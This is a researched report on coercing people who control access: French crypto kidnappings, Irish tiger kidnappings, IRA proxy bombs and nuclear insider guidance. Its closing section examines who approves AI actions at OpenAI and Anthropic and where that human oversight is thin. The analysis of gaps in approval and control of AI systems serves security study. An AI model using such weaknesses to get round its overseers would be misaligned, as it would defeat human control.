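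Poor targeting by inexperienced French crews best explains most of the latest drop. Police work and fuller reporting of failed attacks probably explain some of the rest.

### The yearly risk for one person

If five million people in France own cryptocurrency, about one adult in ten, and attacks continue at the pace of early 2026, the ministry's count works out to 154 attacks a year, or about one for every 32,000 holders. This estimate could be wrong mainly because the number of holders is assumed and some attacks go unreported.

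| Assumption | Yearly risk for an average holder |
|---|---|
| Only attacks that CertiK could verify | 1 in 76,000 |
| The ministry's count | 1 in 32,000 |
| The ministry's count, but only three million holders | 1 in 19,000 |
| Police hear of half the attacks | 1 in 16,000 |
| Police hear of two attacks in 11 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are the risks of being attacked, whether or not anyone pays, averaged across all holders. Attackers mostly target people they believe to be rich, so someone with €200 in an app and no public connection to cryptocurrency faces a much smaller risk than the average. Holders' relatives are also at risk, and some of the 77 attacks fell on relatives who owned no cryptocurrency.

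Any estimate of the risk to a publicly known crypto executive is rough, because the number of attacks and the number of people at risk are both uncertain. Between January 2025 and June 2026, attackers in France targeted at least four well-known founders or executives, or their families: Balland, Pierre Noizat, the head of Binance's French arm, and the entrepreneur whose father lost a finger. That is between two and three a year. The only available number for the people at risk is the 724 who registered with the ministry, which gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 270.

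The list of 724 people is a poor count of executives. Registration is voluntary, so the list may leave some executives out, and Bayard describes those on it as investors. If France has 2,000 publicly known crypto executives, the risk falls to about 1 in 750. The number of attacks could also be far too low. Of the 105 attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied, 27 had victims who were professionals or public figures in the field. The same share of 154 French attacks a year would be about 40, which would put the risk for a group of 724 at 1 in 18.

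The estimates for an executive range from 1 in 18 to 1 in 750, which is too wide for setting an insurance premium or a security budget. Even the lowest estimate is about 40 times the average holder's risk based on the ministry's count. Some public figures may face more than one attack. Two of the people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed had been attacked several times, and both thought that being well known was part of the reason.

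## Why bank kidnappings became less profitable

Irish police recorded eight tiger kidnappings in 2010, seven in 2011 and only one in 2012. By then, banks, cash carriers and the police had spent years trying to make the crime less profitable. But tiger kidnapping seems to have spread in Ireland partly because earlier measures against armed robbers had worked.

### From the counter to the key holder's home

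Lally's *Staff with access to cash can improve their security* describes how the gangs changed targets. Hold-ups at the counter became rarer as banks improved security in their branches, where even a simple buzzer on the entrance door deterred most armed raiders. The gangs turned to robbing the vans that delivered cash. In the first five months of 2005, newspapers reported such a robbery almost every week, and some gangs got close to €1 million. The government and police responded with Operation Anvil, spending more than €20 million on open and covert surveillance of known armed criminals, and van robberies stopped almost at once. Gangs then began going to the homes of key holders, a method that paramilitaries in Northern Ireland had already developed.

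It is believable that some van robbers turned to tiger kidnapping after Operation Anvil, but kidnappings can't have replaced most of the robberies. At one a week, there were about 20 van robberies in five months, whereas the official lists have only one tiger kidnapping for 2005 and four for 2006. Holding a family overnight takes more people and planning than stopping a van, and many of the van robbers presumably couldn't or didn't want to do it. Operation Anvil therefore seems to have prevented far more crimes than it displaced, though the kidnappings were worse for their victims than the robberies.

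### Putting cash out of an employee's reach

The police told Lally that they could not protect thousands of at-risk workers at home. They advised key holders to vary their movements and watch for anyone following them. Colin Dixon had varied his route and his car before the Tonbridge robbery, but the gang still caught him. Limiting what a frightened employee could hand over was the more promising approach.

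The Irish Times' *Issues of the Week* reports that banks and cash carriers installed more time locks, and that crews could reach the money in the back of a van only if trackers and cameras confirmed that the van was in the right place at the scheduled time. In many cases, crews also had to speak to their base before the cash boxes would unlock. This arrangement is close to the remote second controller that Control Risks recommended. A gang holding a driver's family can make the driver do anything he is able to do, but it has no leverage over the person in the control room. In Northern Ireland, the police and private security companies went further and ran joint control rooms that coordinated every cash delivery.

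The bank officials' union, the IBOA, called for banks to keep less cash within reach of staff the day after a gang held a bank official's family at gunpoint in County Kilkenny and demanded €3 million from his branch (Cassidy, *Need to look at cash availability in banks*). The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, largely agreed. He told the Oireachtas (2010) that an employee under "terrible duress" should not be able to reach large amounts of cash. He added that the country should look at how much cash was in circulation, but he wouldn't propose extra charges for consumers (Oireachtas, *Crime Levels*, 2010).

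Banks were slow to act. *AIB to beef up cash security after repeated garda warnings*, by O'Keeffe, describes one of the main banks finally adopting a system that gave guards no access to the cash they delivered to machines. O'Keeffe expected the others to follow, but only because of severe pressure. One likely reason for the delay is that banks pay for safer systems, while much of the harm from unsafe ones falls on employees' families.

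### Telling the police before the money leaves

Under the police's protocol with the industry, no ransom money should leave a bank or reach a gang until the police know about the crime and have had time to prepare a response. The colleagues who helped fill the laundry bags at College Green in 2009 did the opposite. A later minister told the Oireachtas (2011) that the protocols were designed mainly to get the captives back safely, and secondarily to secure arrests.

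The Irish Times' *New security measures foil cashbox theft* describes a case where the procedure worked. Four armed men seized a van driver, his wife and their children, aged two and four, at home in Tullow, County Carlow, at 10.30 on a Wednesday night. It was the driver's day off, but the men sent him to Dublin the next morning to collect a cash box from a van on Grafton Street. They directed him by mobile phone and held his family in an empty house in County Wexford.

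The police already knew of the robbery when the family escaped at 11 a.m. and raised the alarm. A team at police headquarters tracked the driver, let him collect the box, and intercepted him where he was supposed to meet the gang. They recovered the cash, and nobody in the family was hurt. The report mentions no arrests, and it doesn't make clear whether officers stopped the driver before or after his family got free. If they stopped him before, they took a considerable risk with the hostages.

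An official of the security guards' union said that van robberies had fallen considerably since the protocols took effect. He credited closer police surveillance of the gangs and less predictable deliveries. The police said they would change schedules and staff "at the drop of a hat", so a gang that had watched a driver for weeks could find someone else on the route.

### Staff threaten to give up the keys

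According to RANE, the IBOA had raised tiger kidnappings at its annual meeting by October 2006 and asked for a review of security procedures. The Irish Examiner's *Bank staff safety must be a priority* reports that IBOA members later endorsed a resolution under which the union would tell them not to act as key holders unless security improved by September. The general secretary, Larry Broderick, warned that the crime had increased in recent months. The newspaper added that it was more common than the public knew, because nobody had told the media about some cases.

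Employees could rightly argue that holding a key put their families in danger and that they could do little about it themselves. "What can one do in relation to a situation like that", Broderick asked after the Kilkenny attack. If employees had refused to hold keys, the banks would have had an urgent problem, since someone has to open the vault each morning.

But if a bank had found other people to hold the keys, the gangs would only have had different families to target. The threat was useful mainly for forcing banks to change how much a key holder could release. It may have added to the pressure on the banks, though Ahern and the police were pressing them too. Ahern told the Oireachtas (2010) that he and the police commissioner had met the chief executives of several institutions in late 2009.

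### What explains the fall after 2011

The longest official series comes from an answer to the Oireachtas (2013). It covers staff of companies that had signed up to the protocols.

| Year | Tiger kidnappings recorded |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 |
| 2006 | 4 |
| 2007 | 5 |
| 2008 | 2 |
| 2009 | 6 |
| 2010 | 8 |
| 2011 | 7 |
| 2012 | 1 |
| 2013, to mid-November | 2 |

The figures for individual years are unreliable. The 2007 figure, for instance, was three in one earlier answer and one in another. Even so, the fall after 2011 is hard to explain by chance. If kidnappings had continued at the 2009 to 2011 average of seven a year, the chance of three or fewer in the next 22 and a half months would have been about 0.1%. Using the lower average for 2005 to 2011, it would have been about 2%.

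The protocols can't explain the fall by themselves, because they were already in place in early 2009, before most of the recorded kidnappings. The meeting with the chief executives is also a weak explanation, since the two worst years came after it. Perhaps banks needed a year or two to install new equipment and persuade staff to follow the rules, but the press accounts don't date each measure precisely enough to check this.

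The Irish Times considered bank kidnapping one of the riskiest crimes to commit because gang members who were caught received sentences of more than ten and even 20 years. But long sentences deter gangs much less if they don't expect to be caught, and the newspaper also reported that most of the gangs behind about 20 raids over five years escaped conviction. The police recovered very little of the money.

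Prison also keeps kidnappers from committing more kidnappings, which could explain why the number fell so suddenly. RANE reported that police thought some of the kidnappings were connected and suspected an organized gang. If two or three gangs were behind most of the cases, locking up one or two of them could cut kidnappings from seven a year to one. Ahern told parliament in October 2010 that new laws on covert surveillance evidence and organized crime would produce results as the police built their cases, which fits the timing of the fall. But nobody has published a list of which gang committed which kidnapping.

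Falling cash use is a weak explanation for the drop in kidnappings in 2012. People change how they pay over many years, and Irish gangs still found plenty of cash to demand in 2010 and 2011. The decline in cash may have helped keep the number of kidnappings low later.

Arrests probably caused much of the sudden drop, and smaller hauls probably discouraged new gangs from taking over. The evidence for the effect of smaller hauls is thin but suggestive. The earlier raids brought in tens of millions of euros, an average of at least €1 million per raid. A gang that held a van worker's family in Dublin in 2015 got €200,000. Split six ways, that is about €33,000 each, for a crime that could bring 20 years in prison. The College Green money split six ways would have been almost €1.3 million each.

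The official series stops in 2013, although The Irish Times still called such robberies comparatively rare in 2015. Later figures for kidnapping in general can't replace the series. The national total rose from 124 to 155, but it also includes much less serious incidents, according to The Journal's *There were 25% more kidnappings in Ireland last year* (2016).

### The attacker's calculation

All of these measures act on the same simple formula:

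**expected gain = pV − C − qL**

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what the attacker obtains if it does, and C is the cost of carrying it out. The last term is the chance of punishment, q, times its severity in money, L. Remote release of cash boxes lowers p, keeping less cash on site lowers V, early calls to the police raise q, and long sentences raise L. Changing schedules and checks on staff movements raise C because the gang has to watch for longer.

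The 2026 figures for wrench attacks give a rough value for the first term. Attackers obtained about $30 million from 46 attempts, or roughly $650,000 per attempt. That average would be very attractive to attackers if it were typical, but most of it may come from the $24 million taken from the trader Sillytuna in March.

The Block's report of the Chainalysis figures doesn't list the cases in the total, but the Sillytuna theft is probably one of them. It fits the period and the definition, which covers completed thefts and cases where a victim gave up funds. Three other payments from those months, two in France and one in Malaysia, come to just under $5 million. Without the Sillytuna theft, the remaining nine of the 12 successful attacks would have had to bring in about $25 million, or $2.8 million each. With it, the remaining eight would have had to bring in only a little over $1 million between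 them, which seems more likely given what French crews usually get.

| | All 46 attempts | Without the $24 million theft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 26% | 24% |
| Average sum obtained in a success (V) | $2.5 million | $545,000 |
| Expected takings per attempt (pV) | $650,000 | $133,000 |

One $24 million theft therefore makes the average attempt look about five times as profitable. An organizer who hears about it may still expect to repeat it, and may attempt a kidnapping as a result.

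Even $133,000 can be worth it for an organizer. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 for the crew, the data and the vehicles, and the organizer has a 5% chance of serving 25 years, the sentence a Moroccan court gave Badiss Mohammed Bajjou. On average, he makes $83,000 per attempt and serves a year and three months. That is worthwhile for anyone who would accept less than about $66,000 for a year in prison. These costs and odds are invented. Freezes and laundering fees would reduce the organizer's share, but he is still clearly much better off than the crew.

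French police made about 200 arrests in roughly the same period that the interior ministry recorded 77 attacks, or 2.6 arrests per attack. If six people take part in a typical attack, a little over 40% of them are arrested. This estimate is rough because some arrests were for earlier attacks or for plots that the police stopped. A recruit who earns €5,000 and faces a 40% chance of five years in prison can expect an average of two years in prison.

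CertiK (2026) argues that even failed attacks can be rational for crews if the expected payout is high and organizers pass the risk down to disposable recruits. Passing the risk down makes the attacks rational for organizers, but they look like a terrible deal for most recruits on a fixed fee, who presumably accept because they underestimate the risk, need money quickly or are acting under threat themselves. Longer sentences for crews will do little to deter an organizer who doesn't expect to serve them, while lowering p and V affects him directly.

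### What a delay does to the odds

A delay lowers p by giving other people time to notice. Similarly, Chainalysis, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says kidnappings are "much more difficult to execute" than home invasions, partly because attackers spend so long with their victims.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that someone discovers the attack. The chance that it stays hidden for n hours is then 0.95 to the power n, which is about 29% for 24 hours and 2.5% for 72 hours. If nothing else changes, a one-day delay reduces expected takings of $133,000 to about $39,000, which is less than the assumed costs of $50,000. A three-day delay reduces even the $650,000 average to about $16,000.

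The 5% is only an illustration and may be too high. In five well-reported kidnappings, captors held David Balland for about 40 hours, the French magistrate for 30, the entrepreneur's father in Paris for about 48, the family in the Yonne for 23 and the South Korean in Malaysia for 96. The first four ended in rescue and the last in a payment. That is four rescues in 237 hours, or about 1.7% an hour. The true rate could be higher because short kidnappings get less attention and the police usually know about an abduction well before they find the hostage.

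| Length of delay | Still hidden, at 5% an hour | Still hidden, at 1.7% an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 29% | 66% |
| 72 hours | 2.5% | 29% |
| 7 days | 0.02% | 6% |

At the lower rate, a one-day delay leaves the attackers with a good chance and a holder would need several days.

The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent, so that a gang which has stayed hidden for two days is no safer in the next hour than one that has just started. In reality the risk changes through the day and probably jumps in the morning, when a child doesn't arrive at school. Gangs also differ. If half of them face a 1% risk each hour and half face 9%, the average at the start is still 5%, but about 24% of them stay hidden for 72 hours instead of 2.5%. Almost all of those are the careful gangs with the 1% risk. A delay therefore works best against careless gangs, which are the kind that don't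 check for one beforehand.

### Whether delay puts hostages in more danger

A delay that gives the police time to find a hostage also gives the captors more time to hurt that hostage. IFSEC Insider reports that most tiger kidnappings began in the evening or at night. If nobody can open the vault before morning, the gang can still hold the family at gunpoint until then.

Being unable to pay doesn't protect a hostage either. In January 2026, three men in France tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours to try to get $3.5 million from his son, according to Garcia. They gave up when they found out that the son didn't trade crypto. If they had been told of a delay and hadn't believed it, they might also have continued the torture. In the Yonne, the crew did believe in the delay, and took a woman and a child away with them. In Northfield in 1876, robbers killed Joseph Lee Heywood after he told them that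 a time lock kept him from opening the safe.

Attackers also use extreme violence when they can get the money immediately. Sillytuna described four armed men, threats of sexual assault and "axes over your hands and feet" in The Block's *X user 'Sillytuna' claims $24 million stolen in violent crypto attack* (2026). The authorities had not yet confirmed the details. A handful of cases can't settle whether delays make violence more likely, and the published counts of wrench attacks don't separate victims whose money was under a delay from those who could pay at once. Anyone recommending a delay should still plan for the danger to a hostage, for example by making sure that someone outside the home will notice and call the police.

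Supporters of delays reply that a gang may not attack at all if it knows it will have to wait three days. A delay that makes each attack 50% worse for the victims reduces total harm only if it prevents more than a third of attacks. If it makes each attack twice as bad, it has to prevent more than half.

A delay deters attacks on that scale only if attackers know about it beforehand and believe that nobody can shorten it. Banks can achieve this by posting a notice, and a gang that watches a branch for weeks will probably learn how the vault works. A cryptocurrency holder who announces a time lock also reveals that they have funds to protect, and crews working from a leaked list may not look for the announcement anyway.

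The holder also has no employer to impose the delay, but an insurer can partly take that role. AnchorWatch sells a policy that pays up to $100 million if a criminal forces a customer to hand over bitcoin (Fortune, 2025). To qualify, customers must require several people to approve a transfer, and they may also have to use time locks. An insured victim has less reason to resist, but these controls limit how much an attacker can take.

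But a gang can't tell from outside which holders have such a policy. CertiK recommends that wallet providers support delayed withdrawals and spending caps, which users would set up before a crisis. Providers could also turn them on by default. Gangs would then have reason to expect a delay with any holder, and holders wouldn't need to advertise one.

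## Coercing people into acts other than payment

Bank robbers and crypto kidnappers want money, but violence can also force people into other acts, such as driving a bomb to an army post. Anyone who coerced the approver of an AI system's actions would also be demanding an act other than payment. The best-documented cases come from Northern Ireland, where the Provisional IRA began forcing drivers to deliver bombs in 1973. Searches and surveillance had made it harder for its own members to plant bombs and get away. These attacks are called proxy bombs, and the proxy is the driver rather than a threatened relative. In the early attacks, the driver usually had time to get clear before the explosion.

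### The proxy bombs of October 1990

In the early hours of 24 October 1990, IRA gangs forced three men to drive bombs to British Army posts without giving them time to escape. All three were Catholics whom the IRA accused of working for the security forces, according to the Quill Project, a digital history of political negotiations.

Patsy Gillespie, 42, was a civilian cook at the Fort George army base in Derry. In the Irish News (2020), his widow recalls that a gang took him away at midnight, after letting him say goodbye. Some of the gang held his family at gunpoint while others chained him into a van full of explosives. They told him to drive to the Coshquin checkpoint, near the border, and followed him in a car. The bomb exploded as he tried to get out and warn the soldiers, killing him and five of them.

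Near Newry, a second gang seized James McAvoy, 65, apparently because he served police officers at his filling station. As he was about to drive off, one of the men told him to leave the van through the window, not the door. He did so, and a soldier, Ranger Cyril Smith, came over and shouted at him to move the van. Seconds later the bomb killed Smith and injured McAvoy and 13 others. Smith received a posthumous medal for trying to warn his comrades instead of running for cover.

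The third man drove to Lisanelly camp in Omagh while a gang held his family. The main charge failed to explode and nobody died.

All three vehicles reached their targets, but the IRA had relied on more than the drivers' fear. The Irish Times' *Widow of human bomb man wanted to question Martin McGuinness* reports that the IRA had previously ordered Gillespie to drive a bomb into Fort George, and that he stopped at the gate and raised the alarm. In October 1990 the gang tied him down, followed him and left him no time to get away. He could still have refused to drive, but the men with his family would have known almost at once.

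The earlier attack is closer to the bank cases, because Gillespie worked at Fort George and the guards presumably knew him. Coshquin was a checkpoint on a public road that any driver could approach. None of the three men in the October 1990 attacks needed authorization power, so those attacks are evidence of whether a threatened person will carry out an order, but not of whether he will use such power.

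### Drivers who gave a warning

After October 1990, several drivers warned the people they had been sent to attack.

| Attack | What the driver did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1990, Coshquin | Tried to get out and warn the soldiers | Driver and five soldiers killed |
| October 1990, near Newry | Climbed out of the window | One soldier killed |
| October 1990, Omagh | Unknown | Main charge failed |
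| November 1990, County Fermanagh checkpoint | Shouted a warning | Main charge failed |
| February 1991, Magherafelt army base | Unknown | Base wrecked, nobody killed |
| April 1991, near Belleek | Unknown, but a soldier on watch raised the alarm | Post damaged, no casualties |
| April 1993, London, two taxis | Both drivers shouted warnings and left their cars | No casualties |
| December 2013, Belfast city center | Unknown | Partial explosion, no casualties |
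| March 2026, Lurgan police station | Alerted security staff | Bomb made safe |
| April 2026, Dunmurry police station | Unknown, but police sounded the alarm | Bomb exploded, residents escaped injury |

The driver gave a warning in at least four of these 11 drives. None of those four killed anyone, although in one the main charge would have failed anyway. The list is probably incomplete, and for five of the drives it's unclear whether the driver said anything.

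The driver in November 1990 shouted his warning while a gang held his parents at gunpoint. He had obeyed the order to bring the truck to the checkpoint, and he may have hoped that the men at his parents' house wouldn't find out about the warning. Kevin McMullan had less chance of warning anyone at Northern Bank without the gang finding out, because he had to deceive his colleagues for hours and any warning would have stopped the theft.

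In both 2026 attacks, the attackers used food delivery drivers. Reuters' *Hijacked car driven to Northern Irish police station contained improvised bomb, police say* (2026) reports that two masked men stopped a driver late on 30 March and made him drive to the police station in Lurgan. He got out and told security staff that the men had put something in the boot, and the police evacuated more than 100 homes. Newsday (2026) adds that the men forced him at gunpoint.

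Less than four weeks later, a gang sent another driver to the station in Dunmurry. According to Police Professional's *Car bomb explodes outside PSNI station* (2026), police activated the attack alarm as soon as the car was abandoned outside. Walker's *The New IRA terrorists who turn men into bombs* reports that the New IRA, a small group that rejects the peace settlement, claimed responsibility. The reports of these two attacks mention no hostages, so once each driver reached the police, the gangs had little hold on him except his fear of being attacked later.

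### Why the IRA gave up the tactic

Historians mostly attribute the end of the October 1990 tactic to the outrage it caused, including among Catholics and some IRA supporters. At Gillespie's funeral, Bishop Edward Daly called the IRA and its supporters "the complete contradiction of Christianity". The IRA had planned more such attacks but called them off, partly because of this reaction.

*The Moral Parameters of Violence* (2021), a historian's study of how the IRA justified its campaign, argues more generally that the IRA paid attention to what "the community" would accept. These limits were unwritten, and the IRA often discovered them only by crossing them. The journalist Ed Moloney considered the operation uniquely damaging to the IRA's own cause. He also suggested that someone may have intended it to discredit the hardliners who preferred violence to elections, though this would be hard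 to prove.

The study dates the last attempt at this kind of attack to November 1990. The IRA kept using the older kind, in which the driver had a chance to escape, until 1993, when it used taxis in London. It therefore seems to have stopped trying to kill the drivers while continuing to coerce them.

This explanation gives little reassurance about other attackers. The IRA stopped because it needed supporters, even though two of the three bombs had killed soldiers. An organizer who hides his name even from his own crew doesn't depend on a community's support, so he lacks that reason to stop.

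In *Missing their Mark*, Horgan and Bloom use the campaign to warn researchers not to assume that an apparent martyr chose to die. A witness at Coshquin who didn't know about the hostages might have taken Gillespie for a suicide bomber, much as the Belfast police came to suspect a bank employee whose family had been held.

### The filmed home of a Belgian nuclear official

On 30 November 2015, police investigating that month's terrorist attacks in Paris searched a house in Auvelais, Belgium, and found a secretly recorded film. The Center for Public Integrity's *A terrorist group's plot to create a radioactive 'dirty bomb'* (2016) reports that a small camera hidden in a row of bushes had recorded a family's comings and goings. The father was a senior researcher at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre in Mol, which makes a significant share of the world's radioisotopes for hospitals and industry.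 Another surveillance camera in the area had recorded two men collecting the hidden camera at night and driving away with their headlights off.

CNN (2016) reports that a spokesman for the federal prosecutor confirmed the find and said the film was about ten hours long. VRT NWS's *Terrorist suspects filmed nuclear exec's home* adds that someone had tried and failed to destroy the film, and that a passing bus helped investigators locate the house.

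Mohamed Bakkali had rented the house in Auvelais. The police had arrested him four days before the search, and prosecutors charged him with murder and terrorist activity over his alleged part in the Paris attacks, which killed 130 people.

Belgium's nuclear regulator suspected a plan much like a tiger kidnapping. Its spokeswoman, Nele Scheerlinck, said the terrorists "might want to kidnap someone or kidnap his family" to make the researcher hand over radioactive material. They could have used it in a dirty bomb, which spreads such material with ordinary explosives. Her colleagues believed any such plan would have failed because the material was tightly controlled. Some Western experts were less confident because they thought Belgian authorities had long been too casual about security.

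In March 2016 two brothers, Khalid and Ibrahim el-Bakraoui, took part in the suicide bombings in Brussels. Claude Moniquet, a former French intelligence official, claimed that they had done the filming, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Brussels suicide bombers sought radioactive materials* (2016). He said the cell "naively believed" it could use the researcher to get into a laboratory. The prosecutor's office said it could not confirm the information.

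According to the accounts from early 2016, investigators couldn't date the film, so it was unclear whether the group made it before or after the Paris attacks. VRT NWS found no evidence for a newspaper's suggestion that the target was a nuclear power station. None of the accounts mentions a threat to the family or an attempt to seize anyone. The kidnapping plan was an inference from the film and the researcher's job, and a group planning to murder him might have filmed the same things.

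Even if the group did plan a kidnapping, ten hours of footage of a family's movements would not have shown what the researcher could take out of the center alone or who would have to approve the removal.

### How nuclear guidance treats a coerced employee

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the main international guide on this subject, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, which it revised in 2020. The guide lists coercion as a possible motive for an insider, along with money, ideology, revenge and ego. It defines an insider as someone with authorized access who "could commit, or facilitate" a harmful act. Earlier IAEA guidance defined an insider as an adversary, but the newer wording clearly covers an honest employee whose family a gang might take hostage.

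A coerced employee still fits poorly into the guide's categories. An "unwitting" insider doesn't know that an adversary is using him, but a man who opens a door to save his children knows what he is doing. An "insider adversary" acts with awareness, intent and motivation, and may be passive, active but non-violent, or violent. This category does describe the coerced man in a sense, but it groups him with thieves and saboteurs.

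This matters because the guide predicts that non-violent insiders will stop if they are likely to be identified. A thief probably would, since he wants to keep his job and stay out of prison. A coerced employee puts the hostages in danger if he stops, so he may not care about being identified, and may even hope that someone notices. Cameras and the threat of punishment are therefore much less likely to deter him, although cameras can still help the operator detect the act and respond.

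Screening has a similar weakness. The guide tells operators to check applicants' honesty and to look for debts, addictions, grievances and anything else that someone could use to coerce them. These checks could identify an employee who is vulnerable to blackmail. But hostage-taking also works on people who have nothing to hide, because it exploits their attachment to their families, and an employer couldn't screen out that vulnerability without rejecting almost every applicant.

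Loyalty might even make such employees more useful to a kidnapper, because trusted staff get more access under the guide. The guide recommends checking people with more access more often, which is sensible protection against bribery and radicalization. But a check wouldn't help if a gang took the employee's family after it was done.

The guide's more useful measures for this problem work whatever the insider's motives. It advises operators to divide up physical areas, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to be able to complete a harmful act, and to have a written procedure for who can take nuclear material from a store, when, and with whose authorization. If an employee's access works only during a shift, coercers can't send that employee into the store outside those hours. Standard procedures also give colleagues a better chance of noticing that someone is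 behaving oddly.

The IAEA also recommends training that encourages staff to report intimidation of themselves or their families. This training could help during the weeks when a gang is watching or testing an employee. It is less likely to help once the gang has a hostage, because the employee is then afraid to report it.

The agency has begun revising its core recommendations on physical protection, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats. Insider threats are among the priorities.

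### Checking a payment and checking an act

Attackers who force someone to send cryptocurrency in front of them can see within minutes whether it has arrived. When they order an act that happens elsewhere, they need to know more beforehand and usually learn the result later.

| Demand | What the attackers need to know | When they see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto transfer in their presence | Who owns the coins and whether anything delays a transfer | Usually within minutes |
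| Cash carried out of a bank | Who can reach the money and which colleagues must help | At the handover, often hours later |
| Proxy bomb | Who can get a vehicle near the target | When the vehicle arrives, if someone is watching |
| Radioactive material from a research center | What the employee can reach and who must approve its removal | At the handover, if they can tell the material from a harmless substitute |

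Attackers who can immediately see that a victim has resisted or made a mistake can repeat the demand. In a hypothetical case where each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, allowing two more attempts raises the overall chance to 87.5%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a frightened victim usually becomes more compliant. Attackers who learn only the next day that an employee did the job badly may have no second chance, because they have released the hostages or the police are looking for them.

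A coerced person can also pretend to obey while delaying, making a deliberate mistake or telling a colleague, and the attackers may be unable to distinguish this from bad luck. Pretending is much harder when the demand is for money, because the attackers can see how much was sent. To be sure that the victim has carried out an act elsewhere, attackers have to keep the hostages until they have confirmed it.

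But other acts can be as reliable for attackers as payments. At Tonbridge the gang wanted Colin Dixon to get them into the depot, and they could see the gate open, which was at least as easy to check as a bitcoin transfer. A payment can also fail after it arrives, as David Balland's kidnappers apparently found when they couldn't move their ransom. An ordered act is most reliable for attackers when it is simple, takes effect at once in front of them and can't be undone. An approval might have all of these features or none, depending on how the system works.

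The available numbers can't show whether demands for payment succeed more often than demands for other acts, because they measure very different things. Two of the 11 proxy-bomb drives in the table (18%) killed someone, while 26% of wrench attacks in early 2026 led to a payment. Many wrench attacks failed because the victim had no money or the police arrived, whereas the list of proxy bombs mostly leaves out people who refused to drive. Some of the bombs failed for technical reasons, and a bomb that wrecked a base without killing anyone may still have done what the IRA wanted.

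Bunn and Sagan cite a 1980 RAND study of a range of major crimes, which found that coercing employees through their families often succeeds. RAND used those crimes as analogs for threats to nuclear sites, so the finding is only indirect evidence about such sites. Bunn and Sagan also describe kidnapping to force relatives into "certain actions" as a common tactic of Chechen terrorists, but they give no success rate.

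In January 2003, rebels in the Colombian province of Arauca forced three brothers to drive car bombs to military checkpoints and told each that the others would die if he refused. One brother died along with six soldiers. Another survived with serious injuries when only part of his bomb exploded, and at the end of that year nobody knew where the third was.

Other coerced acts may be missing from the record because nobody recognized them as coerced. In 2014 someone drained the lubricant from a turbine at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium, causing millions of dollars in damage. Suspicion fell on the plant's workers, but by early 2016 investigators had not identified the saboteur, according to the Center for Public Integrity. There is no evidence that anyone coerced the saboteur, but investigators could hardly rule it out without a suspect.

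## Who approves AI actions and what their approval controls

An engineer may approve a single command proposed by a coding agent, while a chief executive may decide whether the public can use a new model. How much an attacker could gain by threatening an approver depends on what the approval allows and who else has to agree. The American AI laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic publish fairly detailed rules on these approvals, and both have been changing them quickly. Anthropic revised its main safety policy five times between February and July 2026.

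Nobody approves most of what an AI system does. OpenAI once ran 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent had asked for approval once an hour and each answer had taken 30 seconds, more than 80 people would have had to work without a break. AI laboratories therefore ask for human approval at only a few points, mainly when a model moves to wider use, when a training run starts, when someone wants access to a model's weights, and when an automated monitor flags an action.

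### Moving a model out of research

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes it in detail. In the research stage, models train without internet access. In internal deployment, employees use them for real work, and the models can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. In external deployment, customers use them. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards.

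The first move gets much less public attention than a product launch, but OpenAI describes it as a large change in risk. Approving it gives a model access to the company. The public gets access to the model when the second move is approved.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the final decision on whether to deploy and whether to accept any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Company leadership appoints the group's members, generally for a year, and can decide without the group, which the framework explicitly says has no power to "filibuster".

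The board of directors can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it. Associated Press (2025) described a four-person panel with authority to halt releases it finds unsafe. So one person can formally authorize a release, and a small group can stop it. In practice, other people also have to run evaluations, publish the results and, for the most capable models, arrange outside testing. A chief executive who suddenly ordered them to skip these steps would surprise many employees, but one who accepted a doubtful result at the end of a normal review might not.

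These rules may not last much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

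OpenAI can withdraw a model after release because customers use it through the company's own service. OpenAI says it can already take public models offline, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. But withdrawing a model doesn't repair a system that someone has already broken into with its help.

OpenAI also approves individual vetted experts for access to stronger capabilities than the public gets, through its Daybreak program for cyber defense and its Rosalind program for the life sciences. Approving one applicant releases much less than launching a model, and the company can presumably close the account later.

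### Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) names two decision-makers: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two decision-makers then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

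This looks like dual control, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, which implies a power to refuse. The officer also works for the company that the chief executive runs, so the two may not be fully independent.

Normally the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, learn of the decision only after the two have made it. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Requiring more approvals in that case is reasonable, since a company under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost anything.

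Anthropic can release an ordinary model between two Risk Reports, although a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets its own risk analysis at release. The officer's duty to approve deployment decisions therefore matters more from day to day than the joint decision on the report.

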